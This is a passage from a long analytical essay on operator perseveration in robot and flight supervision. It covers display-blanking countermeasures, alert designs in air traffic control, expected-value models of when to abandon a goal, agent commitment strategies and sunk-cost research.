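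Moving one person noticeably weakens the evidence about behaviour, though it still favours the countermeasure. The evidence about awareness is the same in both versions, because in each the treated operators who continued had understood the conflict. Eight of 12 controls missed the failure, compared with none of the 11 treated operators (p ≈ 0.001).

### Whether the controls were new people

The 12 controls, eight of whom persisted, were probably also in the experiment that Dehais and colleagues published in 2012, in which nine of 13 persisted, so the similar result is probably not an independent replication. No paper states this overlap, but the averages suggest that the 2012 sample consists of the 12 controls and one more person.

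- Age: the 12 controls had a mean age of 28.25, so their ages add up to 339. The 13 operators had a mean of 27.84, for a total of about 362. The difference is one extra 23-year-old. Adding that person to the controls would give a standard deviation of about 6.52 years, and the 2012 paper reports 6.53.
- Areas looked at during the failure: the controls averaged 4.66, for a total of 56. In the 2012 paper, nine people averaged 3.11 and four averaged 7.75, which makes 28 + 31 = 59. The extra person would have looked at three areas, a typical count for someone who persisted.

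Subtracting the totals for the other measures also gives believable values for the same person, who would have spent about 94% of the time on the video with a heart rate 26 beats above resting level. The behaviour also matches, because both samples contain four people who let the robot go and the larger one contains one more who persisted. Any single match could be luck, but if the groups were unrelated, subtraction could easily have given implausible or impossible values, such as an age of 70 or minus five areas looked at.

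If the reported standard deviations for education are correct, the 12 controls cannot all be among the 13 operators. The means are compatible with an extra person who had 14 years of schooling, but the standard deviation is 2.27 for the controls and 1.86 for the operators. Squaring each standard deviation and multiplying by one less than the number of people gives the total squared distance from the mean. This total is about 56.7 for the 12 controls and 41.5 for the 13 operators, but adding a person to a group can never reduce it.

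One of the standard deviations may be a misprint, or the samples may overlap less than the other figures suggest. The overlap is an inference, though a fairly strong one. It doesn't invalidate the comparison between treated and untreated operators, but adding the two results together to report that 17 of 25 untreated operators persevered would probably count some operators twice.

### The flight-simulator test that came first

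The idea of hiding a display came from research on pilots. *GHOST*, a 2003 paper by Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, describes a fuel-management exercise with ten pilots in a simulator. One of them flew to a waypoint in the belief that it was a refuelling area, although the cockpit map showed otherwise. When the fuel level did not rise, the pilot assumed they had missed the waypoint and turned round to try again. Because this assumption explained each failure, the pilot never questioned the destination and kept trying until the tank was empty.

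The researchers then built a simulator named GHOST, in which an experimenter at another computer could blank, blink or fade any display and write messages on it. Nineteen pilots flew a short trip from Toulouse-Blagnac airport to Francazal, where bad visibility made landing dangerous, so the safe decision was to fly back to Blagnac. The countermeasure removed the instrument pilots were using to find Francazal, showed two short warnings in its place, and then displayed an explanation and advice to return on the central screen.

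All seven pilots who flew without the countermeasure kept trying to land. Four hit the ground, and three landed when the runway happened to appear between fog banks. Of the 12 who received the countermeasure, nine flew back to Blagnac and said afterward that it had changed their minds. Two others persisted and explained that they had flown badly on purpose to test the simulator. The last pilot crashed after five circuits of the airfield and reported noticing no countermeasure.

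Dehais and colleagues cited this test in 2011 and reported that two of 13 treated pilots knew the danger and consciously continued to land. The thirteenth is probably a pilot who flew a separate engine-failure scenario and made an emergency landing after receiving the countermeasure. The two deliberate cases are poor evidence of commitment to a goal, because those pilots crashed the simulator out of curiosity.

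Fisher's test gives a p of about 0.003 for the landing scenarios, but the number of circuits the pilots flew around the airfield suggests that the two groups may not be comparable. Five of the seven untreated pilots crashed or landed after a single circuit, while every treated pilot had flown at least two before the experimenter triggered the countermeasure. Random assignment would put all five one-circuit flights in the untreated group only about once in 550 times. The paper does not explain how the researchers assigned the pilots. Pilots who go round again may be more cautious than those who descend into fog at the first attempt, and cautious pilots may also be more willing to turn back.

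The GHOST test nevertheless adds something that the robot test lacks, because its pilots were already persisting when the countermeasure came. The fog was also in front of them, so they were not ignorant in the way the robot operators were, but they had failed to act on it. The message gave them a judgement and an alternative, and four military pilots compared it with what a human co-pilot would have suggested. The GHOST pilots fall somewhere between unaware and deliberate perseveration, and good advice might have worked on them without any blank display.

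The wording of the message also mattered. Pilots ignored an early version, "Don't land", because they took it for a bug in the simulator. They understood at once when the researchers changed it to an instruction to fly back to Blagnac or break off the approach immediately.

GHOST grew into a research programme with Airbus, and *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* presents two preliminary experiments from it. Dehais and colleagues later cite that work as evidence that countermeasures helped both light-aircraft and commercial pilots. The group also tried showing pilots a short video of the urgent action, such as pulling the stick. In their later review, Dehais and colleagues report that a preliminary study found the video could halve pilots' response times. This might help someone who has seen an alarm and is slow to act, but the pilot still has to look at the video.

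### Alerts for air traffic controllers

Air traffic control offers a better test of whether removing the picture is necessary, because researchers in that field have compared removal with other ways of attracting attention. In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) had 30 specialists, five of them controllers, guide an aircraft along a route on a simulated radar screen. Alerts appeared on other aircraft far from the one they were guiding, and participants had to click on each alert as soon as they saw it. Each of the five alert designs appeared 240 times in total.

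| Design | Alerts missed, out of 240 | Effect on the guiding task |
|---|---|---|
| Static coloured text, in operational use | 20 | None evident |
| Blinking coloured text, in operational use | 21 | None evident |
| Yellow chevrons pulsing around the aircraft's label | 0 | None evident |
| Circles closing in on the aircraft from the one being guided | 0 | Worse performance |
| Rest of the screen darkened while the aircraft vibrates | 0 | Worse performance |

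The darkened screen most resembles the robot countermeasure, and Imbert and colleagues based it on the same idea. Other aircraft faded within 300 milliseconds, and the screen stayed dark until the participant responded or 20 seconds had passed. Nobody missed it, but participants complained that it forced them to abandon work that might matter more than the alert, and that they had trouble resuming that work. In the debriefing, it was the only design that seemed unusable in air traffic control.

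The chevrons prevented misses just as well without hiding anything. A large moving shape can evidently reach a busy operator, which counts against the claim that added information cannot. However, the participants knew that alerts were coming and had instructions to deal with them first, whereas the robot operators had no such instruction and were absorbed in what they thought was the main job.

Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020), in *Red Alert*, tested a gentler version with 22 experienced controllers and heavier traffic. With each alert, an orange-red tint covered the whole screen for 300 milliseconds, at 15% opacity, which left everything readable. Each controller worked through one 15-minute scenario with the tint and one without it, each with six alerts. The controllers detected 69.4% of the alerts with the tint and 57.9% without it, and their average response time fell from 9.7 to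 6.4 seconds. They did not guide aircraft measurably worse with the tint.

The researchers deliberately did not tell the controllers about the tint. The half who worked out its purpose detected 91.7% of the alerts when it was present, and the other half detected 47.0%. The second group had seen the flash but thought that the software or the screen was faulty, or that the experimenters were trying to distract them.

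Understanding the tint probably explains only part of that gap. Saint-Lot and colleagues report that the tint made no difference to the controllers who misunderstood it, so they must also have detected around 47% of alerts without it. For the overall average without the tint to reach 57.9%, the other half must have detected nearly 69%. They were already better at spotting alerts, which may be why they worked out the tint's purpose. Training would remove the confusion, but it might not bring everyone up to 92%.

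People who saw an unexplained change on the screen took it for a malfunction, as with the early GHOST message. An operator whose robot is already behaving strangely would have even more reason to do so. A video that goes black for a second looks like a lost connection, and in the robot test the explanation that followed may have kept operators from mistaking it for one.

The blinking text also did much worse in the heavier traffic, where controllers missed about 42% of the blinking alerts without the tint, compared with about 9% for Imbert and colleagues' participants. The chevrons' perfect score might not hold in those conditions either. No one seems to have repeated the robot test with new operators since 2011, or to have compared overlaying a message with removing the video.

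### Detecting when an operator needs interrupting

In the robot test, the experimenter started the countermeasure for everyone in the treated group. A working system would have to detect automatically whether an operator was stuck, and the ISAE and ONERA researchers hoped to do this using signals from the operator's body. In *Towards human operator 'state' assessment*, Pizziol, Dehais and Tessier (2011) combine gaze position and heart rate using fuzzy rules, which let a condition such as "focused" be true to a degree.

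The program Tessier and Dehais describe computes a focus score from the share of time the operator spends on the video, the number of areas they look at and how often they switch between areas. It computes a cardiac stress score from heart rate and its variability. It then uses expert rules to merge the two scores into an index of tunneling, with a low, medium or high alert level.

The index was already high before the battery failed for both operators whose recordings are plotted, so a system that acted on it alone would probably have blanked the screen while they were still reading the target with a healthy battery. The index cannot distinguish the close attention the task requires from attention that has gone on too long.

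Heart rate contributes little to a quick decision. Dehais and colleagues note that it varies widely between people, responds to emotion as well as effort, and is hard to interpret over short periods. They prefer gaze, which also shows which display the operator is looking at and therefore which one to remove. Regis and colleagues therefore concentrate on eye measures for detecting tunneling in robot supervision. *Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction* (2019) explores another eye measure with 13 people doing simulated piloting tasks. A self-affine signal has a similar statistical pattern over short and long stretches of time, once rescaled. The idea is that this pattern in a pilot's gaze might change with the pilot's mental state.

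Even with better sensors, most of a detector's alarms could be false because perseveration is rare. Suppose that an operator perseveres in one minute out of every 1,000, and that a detector is right 90% of the time both when the operator is persevering and when they are not. In 1,000 minutes it will probably catch the one real case but also raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 of its interruptions would be justified.

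Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an interruption does. Let p be the probability that the operator is persisting without realizing it, B the benefit of interrupting if so, and C the harm of interrupting an operator who is doing the right thing. Hiding the display is worthwhile only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, if p is greater than C/(B + C). If a mistaken interruption does a tenth as much harm as a justified one does good, p has to exceed about 9%. With the imaginary detector, p is under 1%, far below that threshold.

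Removing the video for four seconds could cause a serious collision. The vehicle is within 1.5 metres of the target while the operator reads it, and at a walking pace of one metre per second it could cover that distance before the video returns. Dehais and colleagues avoided this by stopping the robot, which is usually possible with a ground vehicle but not with an aeroplane. They recommend the countermeasure only as a last option, in highly hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed, and consider it best suited to displays whose information also appears elsewhere.

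They also want a reliable analysis of the situation before any decision to hide information. GHOST's conflict tracker, an early attempt at such an analysis, used flight data rather than the pilot's pulse. The program listed the mission's goals, the plan for reaching each goal and the conditions crucial to it. An inconsistency with the plan counted as a conflict only if it involved a crucial condition. On the approach to Francazal, for example, poor visibility was a conflict, but the program would register a wrong flap setting without treating it as one, because the aircraft could still land.

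The same approach would be simpler with the low-battery robot. Its software can detect that the battery is low, that a recall is active and that somebody is pushing the joystick. In the 2011 control group, two-thirds of the operators in that situation were persisting without knowing why the robot was leaving, far above the 9% threshold. A rule that stopped the robot and displayed the reason for the recall whenever an operator took back control would need no eye tracker or heart monitor. It would sometimes delay an operator who already knew about the battery by a few seconds, with a message that told them nothing new.

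## When giving up a goal is the right choice

In the countermeasure test, one operator knowingly stayed at the target. This broke the procedure, but procedures can be too strict, so judging whether persistence is an error requires a standard beyond the procedure itself. Philosophers and AI researchers have worked on such standards since the 1980s, largely to design artificial agents that don't drop their goals at every distraction or hold on to them forever.

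### A rule for dropping goals

An influential rule comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. Their paper opens with a story about a robot called Willie, which is at first too ready to abandon its tasks and then too committed to them. An agent has what they call a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes that this is not yet true, and keeps the goal until it believes at least one of the following:

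- It has achieved the goal.
- It can never achieve the goal.
- The reason for the goal has gone.

The third condition is optional. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent "fanatically committed" if it gives up a goal only under the first two conditions, and call a commitment "relativized" if it also depends on a reason. An operator fanatically committed to reading both sides of the target would hold the robot there until the battery died, because a low battery doesn't complete the reading, and doesn't make it impossible until the last moment. The ISAE operators had learned a goal closer to a relativized one, which was to read the target as long as no recall was in force.

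All the conditions for giving up a goal concern what the agent believes. The nine operators who missed the low-battery warning believed that they had not finished, that they still could, and that the mission still required it, so they were following the rule when they continued. Their mistake, if they made one, was not keeping their beliefs up to date. The rule does not specify how hard an agent must look for signs that its goal has been achieved, has become impossible, or is no longer needed.

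The conditions are also all-or-nothing, whereas the operator who stayed on purpose faced a question of degree. When the battery runs low, the target is still readable and its message may still be useful, but reading it carries a greater risk of losing the robot.

### The value of continuing

Some illustrative numbers, which do not come from any experiment, show how to weigh that risk. Suppose that identifying the target is worth 10, losing the robot costs 100, and an operator who continues has a 0.8 chance of finishing. Let r be the chance of losing the robot by staying. If returning now counts as zero, the expected value of continuing is:

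0.8 × 10 − 100r = 8 − 100r

Suppose an operator has an 80% chance of reading a target worth 10 points, and continuing carries a probability r of losing a robot worth 100 points. Continuing is the better choice only if r is below 0.08. At r = 0.05 the operator gains 3 points on average by staying, and at r = 0.2 the operator loses 12. The threshold is this low because the robot is worth ten times as much as the target. Even with a 90% chance of getting the robot home, the operator should leave.

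Giving the return a value of zero assumes that the target is lost for good once the robot leaves. If the robot could recharge and come back for a second attempt worth 6 on average, continuing would have to be worth more than 6, and the threshold would fall to 0.02. An operator who overlooks the second attempt will therefore stay too long.

Time already spent does not enter the calculation. If the operator has already used three minutes, and that time is valued at 5, the loss lowers the value of both staying and leaving by 5, so the difference between them does not change. Economists call such an unrecoverable loss a sunk cost, and people often let it influence them anyway. The three minutes may still be useful as evidence about the chance of finishing. If the operator is no closer to reading the target, that chance may be 0.4 rather than 0.8, which would halve the threshold to 0.04.

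The time needed to finish matters because the robot is at risk for as long as the work continues. Suppose that each second at the target carries a 0.002 chance of losing the robot. The operator should stay if the work needs another 20 seconds, which carries a total risk of about 0.04, but leave if it needs another 60, which raises the risk to about 0.11. The break-even point is a little over 40 seconds.

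Finishing a nearly complete task can be sensible, even though it may look like attachment to past effort. If two operators each need 20 more seconds and have the same battery level and chance of success, they should make the same choice, even if one has just arrived and the other has worked for three minutes.

The constant risk per second is a simplification. With a real battery, the risk is probably small while the robot has more charge than it needs to get home, then rises steeply. Near that point, an operator who slightly misjudges the charge could lose the robot.

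### The value of looking

This calculation helps only an operator who knows that the risk has changed. Suppose there is a 0.02 chance that, since the operator last checked the status panel, an event has cancelled the goal by raising the chance of losing the robot to 0.38. With the earlier numbers, continuing would then be worth 8 − 38 = −30, so noticing the event would save 30. Checking the panel is therefore worth up to 0.02 × 30 = 0.6.

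The operator should look if doing so reduces the expected value by less than 0.6. Looking away from the video might lower the chance of finishing by six percentage points or raise the chance of wrecking the robot by 0.6 of a percentage point, and either would be a reduction of 0.6. The added risk of wrecking the robot is plausible with the camera so close to a metal panel, so an operator in the middle of a delicate manoeuvre might reasonably wait a few seconds before looking.

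The chance that something is wrong grows with the time since the operator last looked. Let k be the loss from each glance, λ the chance per second of an event that should cancel the goal, and d the loss for each second that the event goes unnoticed. Looking every T seconds causes a loss of k/T per second. An event goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, which adds an expected loss of λdT/2 per second. The total is lowest when T = √(2k/λd). If k is 0.1, λ is 0.001 and d is 1, the operator should look about every 14 seconds. If moving the battery display closer to the video cut the loss from each glance to a quarter, the best interval would halve.

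An operator should check the panel at once when the robot does something surprising. When the robot unexpectedly drives away from the target, the chance that something has cancelled the goal is much higher than 0.02. If it is one in two, a glance is worth up to 15, which is more than the target itself. Even at one in ten, it is worth 3. The nine operators may have been right not to check the panel while the robot was behaving normally, but not checking after it started to leave is harder to justify. Even if they thought the robot had gone back to scanning, a glance was worth taking unless they were very sure.

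Failing to check the panel and failing to stop are separate errors. An operator may check the panel every few seconds and still carry on when the chance of losing the robot is 0.3, or may be ready to stop as soon as the battery runs low but never look at the battery icon. The errors also interact, because checking the panel doesn't help an operator who would carry on whatever it showed.

### How often to reconsider

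Someone who notices a change must still decide what to do about it, which takes time. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied the effect of this delay with a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear. Some of their agents reconsidered their plans at every clock tick, some after a fixed number of ticks, and some only after completing their current plan.

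According to Cariani's summary in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the agents that never reconsidered did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening sound decisions. When it changed very fast, the agents that reconsidered constantly did best. Plans soon go out of date in a fast-changing world, and an agent that never reconsiders may head for a hole that no longer exists.

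In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer Tileworld, with 14 degrees of commitment, 11 rates of change and 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it perceived. The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank.

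Pollack explains this pattern with two opposing effects. A faster world presents more options and leaves less time to think about them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. In the fastest world, both agents did very badly.

The two studies had different results in environments that changed very quickly. There, constant reconsideration worked better than commitment in Kinny and Georgeff's simulations, but never in Pollack's. One likely reason is that even Pollack's committed agents would consider an option that conflicted with their plans if it looked important enough.

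Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) had proposed this override in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* and illustrated it with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computers. Rosie sets out to replace a burnt-out display tube and finds that someone has just turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is worthwhile here because turning a knob is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable and works out that repair is slightly better than replacement, but spends so long deliberating that fitting the new tube straight away would have been better. Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can avoid both wasted deliberation and missed improvements, because an override that reduces one tends to increase the other.

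The low-battery mission had one important change in about four minutes, which is slow by these standards and seems to favour an operator who rarely reconsiders the plan. But an operator who misses that change could lose the robot, whereas a Tileworld agent that misses a change usually loses a few points and goes on to the next hole. An override suits such a mission well because the operator can ignore nearly everything except a short list of signals that always require reconsidering the plan.

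Cariani stresses that the override must take much less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. Checking whether an icon is orange takes almost no thought. However, an override responds only to changes the agent perceives, so the nine operators could have had a good one that nothing triggered.

### The case for stubbornness

In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) give limited time for thought as one of three reasons why stubborn goals can be useful. They argue that psychologists are often too quick to treat persistence as a bias, because behaviour that loses points in a short laboratory task may serve people well over a lifetime.

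Holton and colleagues give the example of a person who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner. The decision saves thought for the rest of the day, since the shopper can ignore the ingredients for every other dish. It also lets other people help, for instance by picking up the pasta. But the shopper may overlook something better. An earlier experiment that Holton and colleagues cite suggests that a chosen goal filters what people notice.

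Holton and colleagues also point out that people may be willing to change how they pursue a goal but not the goal itself. A shopper whose usual shop has run out of lasagne sheets may drive across town for some rather than cook something else. Similarly, the operators who steered back to the target treated the robot's departure as an obstacle when it was a reason to reconsider the goal.

The second benefit is protection from temptation. People often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are distant, then switch when the smaller one is close. The cook who has already settled on a plan is less likely to give in when passing a take-out restaurant. As evidence, Holton and colleagues cite a study in which reminding people of a personal goal, such as studying, made them slower to recognise a word for a related temptation, such as "basketball". They acknowledge that computational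 researchers have hardly explored this mechanism.

Persistent goals also provide motivation. Holton and colleagues cite the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people may take up a sport for exercise or company but play to win once the game has begun. A concrete aim guides each move better than an abstract one like health. Similarly, an operator may accept a mission because somebody needs information, then concentrate on getting the writing into view. But the operator may keep pursuing that concrete aim after it has stopped serving the original purpose.

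Philosophers call the reasonable refusal to reopen a decision rational non-reconsideration. Michael Bratman holds that it can be rational to keep an intention without even considering whether to re-examine it, if this comes from a reasonable habit. A good habit will sometimes produce a bad result, so one lost robot does not prove that its operator was irrational. But the habit has to suit the situations the operator is likely to meet, including hazards covered in training.

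Richard Holton, another philosopher, gives more weight to temptation, which can change a person's judgement about what is best as well as their desires. He describes a resolution as an intention to do something and a second intention not to let temptation get in the way. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. If so, resolving firmly to stop may not help an operator much when the target is nearly readable.

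### Operators who have learned to stop on a signal

The case for persisting with a goal is weak for an operator who has learned to let the robot return when its battery runs low. Holton and colleagues suggest that commitment should be strongest when there are many alternatives, when information is hard to obtain, or when temptation is likely. The ISAE operator had only one alternative, letting the robot return, and could see that it was needed by glancing at the screen.

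The operator was tempted to finish the reading, so the plan to stop was the one that needed protecting. Richard Holton's argument counts against deciding on the spot that there is time for one more look, because a nearly finished task could distort the operator's judgement. Following the procedure also saves thought, since its designers have already weighed the risk and the operator only has to let go of the joystick.

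According to a principle in Richard Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), people should not form an intention that they already believe they ought to reconsider and revise when the time comes to act. An operator who has practised the low-battery drill knows that a recall should end the reading, and so should not set out with an unconditional intention to read both sides of the target. The intention should include the exception from the start, as a relativized goal does.

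Operators need not always obey a recall. Suppose half of all low-battery warnings come when the robot has ample charge, so staying carries a 0.02 chance of losing it, and the other half come when it has too little, so the chance is 0.3. With the earlier values, staying gains 6 on average in the safe cases and loses 22 in the dangerous ones. An operator who always leaves gets zero in both, and so forgoes the gain in the safe cases.

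If an operator decides case by case and judges correctly with probability a in either kind of case, the expected value is 0.5 × 6a − 0.5 × 22(1 − a), or 14a − 11, which is positive only if a is above about 0.79. An operator who is right three times out of four would therefore do better to follow the rule every time. Better information about the battery might raise an operator's accuracy above that level, and it would then be better to let the operator decide.

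## Commitment and escalation: theories and experiments

An operator who decides case by case whether to obey a recall needs accurate judgement, and commitment to the target may distort it. Psychologists have studied such distortions since the 1970s, often by asking students to imagine that they run a company. Their main subject is escalation of commitment, in which people put more resources into a failing course of action after bad news about it. The participants in these experiments know the bad news, so the results apply mainly to deliberate perseveration.

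### The theories behind the commitment explanation

Dehais and colleagues cite Festinger (1957), Milgram (1974), and Beauvois, Bungert and Mariette (1995) for the claim that longer and stronger commitment makes a goal harder to drop. These works describe different processes, some of which would also give an operator a reason to let the robot go.

According to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done, and they reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. An operator who has worked hard to hold the robot near the target and then learns that the battery is low could stop, or could decide that the target is vital or the battery gauge unreliable, and carry on. The theory therefore predicts changes in belief as well as behaviour. An experimenter could test this by asking operators to rate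 the target's importance and the gauge's reliability before and after the warning.

The 1995 paper belongs to a line of French research, associated with Beauvois and Joule, that ties commitment to acts rather than attitudes. An act binds people most when they chose it freely, did it in public and cannot undo it. The paper distinguishes commitment to an activity from commitment to complying with a request, and the low-battery operators had arguably made both. They committed themselves to reading the target when they took the joystick near it, but they had also accepted procedures that required letting the robot return, and it is not obvious which commitment should prevail.

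Milgram's volunteers gave another person what they believed were electric shocks, increasing in steps of 15 volts, while an experimenter told them to continue. Milgram argued that the small steps helped to keep them going, since anyone who stopped would have to admit that the previous, slightly weaker shock had also been wrong. Steering a robot round a target also commits a person gradually, through small corrections. But the ISAE researchers had told their operators to let the robot go, so obedience would make them more likely to stop.

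These works support the idea that earlier acts can commit people to a course of action. They give weaker support to the claim about time, because none of them rests on a comparison between people who have pursued the same goal for shorter and longer periods. Milgram argued that stopping gets harder with every step, but only volunteers who had not already refused reached the later steps. Few refusals late in the sequence could therefore mean that the people most inclined to refuse had already stopped.

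### Responsibility for a bad decision

Staw (1976) tested whether people escalate to justify their earlier choices. Abandoning a failing project means admitting that choosing it was a mistake, and investing more puts off that admission. If self-justification drives escalation, people should escalate most when they made the original choice themselves and it turned out badly.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, describe and repeat Staw's experiment. Staw asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of its two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, which were either good or bad for the chosen division, and divided another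 $20 million between the two. Students gave more to the previously chosen division if they had chosen it themselves, and more after bad results than after good ones. Responsibility for the first choice had a larger effect after bad results, as self-justification theory predicts.

Dhanda and colleagues gave the same task to 400 people recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20 million they gave to the division chosen first, in millions of dollars.

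| Results of the first investment | Participant had chosen the division | Another officer had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 |

People again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, but bad results now made them give less. Being responsible for the choice raised the allocation by about $2.5 million after good results and only $1.4 million after bad ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but self-justification predicts a larger effect after bad results. Even people responsible for a failing choice put more than half of the new money into the other division. An earlier attempt to repeat Staw's experiment with Polish speakers had also failed.

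The remaining effect, that of responsibility, may have a simpler explanation than a need to protect one's self-image. People who made the first choice presumably picked the division they thought was better, and some may still have thought so after five bad years. Those who inherited the choice had no particular reason to agree. The result could therefore come from a difference of opinion about the divisions.

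Self-justification would explain little of the operator's persistence in the low-battery mission, because the experimenter chose the target and nobody could blame the operator for a flat battery. The theory would apply better to an operator who had picked this target from several, or who had ignored an earlier warning and now had to defend that decision.

A related theory holds that people persist because they expect to regret quitting. Wong and Kwong (2007) tested it with a story about a bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. They reported that people were more willing to continue the bet if they would learn the outcome even if they withdrew. Dhanda and colleagues ran a version with 568 people and found neither this effect nor an effect of responsibility on escalation.

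### Money spent and work nearly finished

According to the sunk-cost explanation, people may continue because they have already spent something, even when they have no bad decision to defend. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine that they were president of an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing the plane. Another 60 students were asked instead about an employee's proposal to spend the last $1 million on developing such a plane from scratch, and only 10 (17%) agreed.

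These stories differ in how close the plane is to completion as well as in how much money has already been spent. In the first, most of the work is done, so the next payment buys a finished plane. Arkes and Blumer tried another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. This shows that students had not rejected the new plane just because a $1 million plane sounded inferior, but the project with past spending was still also the one closer to completion.

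Later researchers varied the amount already spent and the project's closeness to completion separately. Conlon and Garland (1993) found that people were more willing to continue when a project was closer to completion, but that prior spending made no difference. Moon (2001) found that both mattered. An operator who has spent longer at the target has usually also made more progress in reading it, so one who refuses to leave near the end may be responding to how little remains, which can be a good reason to stay.

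Another of Arkes and Blumer's results fits the sunk-cost explanation less well than they suggest. Students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the expensive trip. In another version, students had won a free trip and chose between the same two destinations, and 44 of 86 (51%) still picked the trip worth $100. Arkes and Blumer treat this as a weak test of personal involvement, but it also suggests the higher price may have attracted students whether or not they had paid it.

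Arkes and Blumer's field experiment is better evidence, because people spent real money and did not know they were in a study. The ticket office at Ohio University's theatre sold season tickets at full price ($15) or at a discount of $2 or $7, assigned at random. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference was significant only on one-tailed tests, which assume the direction of the difference in advance, and it had disappeared by the second half. If the effect is real, a past payment can influence behaviour for months before the influence fades, which makes it hard to say what it would do within a four-minute mission.

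Time already spent may also commit people less to a course of action than money does. Soman proposed this in 2001, and *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* takes it as the main hypothesis for a replication. Losses can even discourage further spending. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a replication of several well-known decision problems, 90% of people who imagined losing $10 would still buy a ticket, while 77% of those who imagined losing the ticket would pay for another. An operator who has already made several failed attempts at a target might likewise feel that they have put enough effort into it.

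Arkes and Blumer think that people continue because they do not want to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine having paid $3 for one dinner and $5 for an identical one, and to choose which to eat if they had to throw the other away. Twenty-one chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one, but 66 had no preference. Later evidence for the idea is mixed, and *Revisiting the psychology of waste* found results only partly consistent with those Arkes published in 1996. The idea suggests a simple experiment with operators, in which the software either saves a half-finished reading for a later visit or discards it. If operators dislike waste, they should leave sooner when the software saves the reading.

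### Spending can change what people expect

The most relevant of these results for operators is that people thought a project more likely to succeed when they had already invested in it. Arkes and Blumer asked two more groups of students how likely the radar-blank plane was to succeed financially. Students whose scenario had $10 million already spent put the chance at 41% on average, and those whose scenario had nothing spent put it at 34%. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or whether people raised it to justify continuing.

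One operator in the countermeasure test knowingly stayed at the target. An unfinished reading might similarly have led that operator to overestimate the remaining battery, though one case is not enough to tell. Researchers could show the same battery gauge to operators who are halfway through a reading and to others who are only watching, and ask both groups how many seconds the robot can safely stay. If the operators who were halfway through a reading gave longer times, that would be evidence that commitment affects judgement about risk.

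Even a small distortion in perceived risk could change the operator's decision. If an operator should leave once the chance of losing the robot reaches 8%, as in the earlier example, one who faces a 10% risk but perceives it as 7% will stay, even after weighing the costs and benefits correctly.

Teaching operators about sunk costs might not help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip problem to 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, and 20 of them chose the expensive trip. So did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics and 19 of 59 who had.

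### When leaving feels like a loss

Arkes and Blumer also draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people evaluate gains and losses. People judge outcomes relative to a reference point, usually what they have now or expect to have. A loss affects them more than a gain of the same size, but each further loss adds less pain than the one before. Someone who already feels behind will therefore risk losing more for a chance to get back to the reference point. People also give extra weight to a loss that is certain, and abandoning a project usually makes its loss certain.

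The same operator could then make opposite choices depending on whether they feel they have already won the target. Suppose a gain of x points feels worth √x and a loss of x points feels like −2√x. The target is worth 10 points and the robot 100. If the operator stays, they have a 0.8 chance of reading the target and getting the robot home, and a 0.2 chance of losing the robot without reading the target.

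If the operator sees the target as something still to gain, leaving has a value of 0, and staying has a value of:

0.8√10 − 0.2 × 2√100 ≈ −1.5

The operator leaves. If the operator already counts the target as won, leaving means a certain loss of 10 points, and staying means a 0.2 chance of losing 110:

- Leaving: −2√10 ≈ −6.3
- Staying: −0.2 × 2√110 ≈ −4.2

Now the operator stays, although staying is 12 points worse on average in both cases. An operator who has read one side of the target and can almost see the other may well count the target as already won.

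People take more risks when facing losses than gains, but the difference is smaller than in this example. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 84% of people avoided the risky option when the outcomes were gains, and 56% still avoided it when the outcomes were losses. Even so, prospect theory predicts that operators will persist more if a recall message tells them they are about to lose the target than if it tells them they are about to save the robot.

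### Commitment without any investment

Past investment cannot be the whole explanation, because people also stick to goals in which they have invested nothing. Holton and colleagues cite an experiment by Chu and Schulz (2022) in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some saw the costs before choosing and others only afterward. Those who saw them afterward tended to keep their goal, though they had not yet put any effort into it.

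Salespeople exploit something similar with low-balling. A customer agrees to buy a car at a discount, the dealer withdraws the discount, and the customer often buys the car anyway. Arkes and Blumer distinguish low-balling from sunk costs because the customer has made only a verbal commitment and has no money to lose. However, the low-battery mission is much like low-balling, because the operator agrees to take the reading while the battery is healthy and the task becomes riskier as the battery drains.

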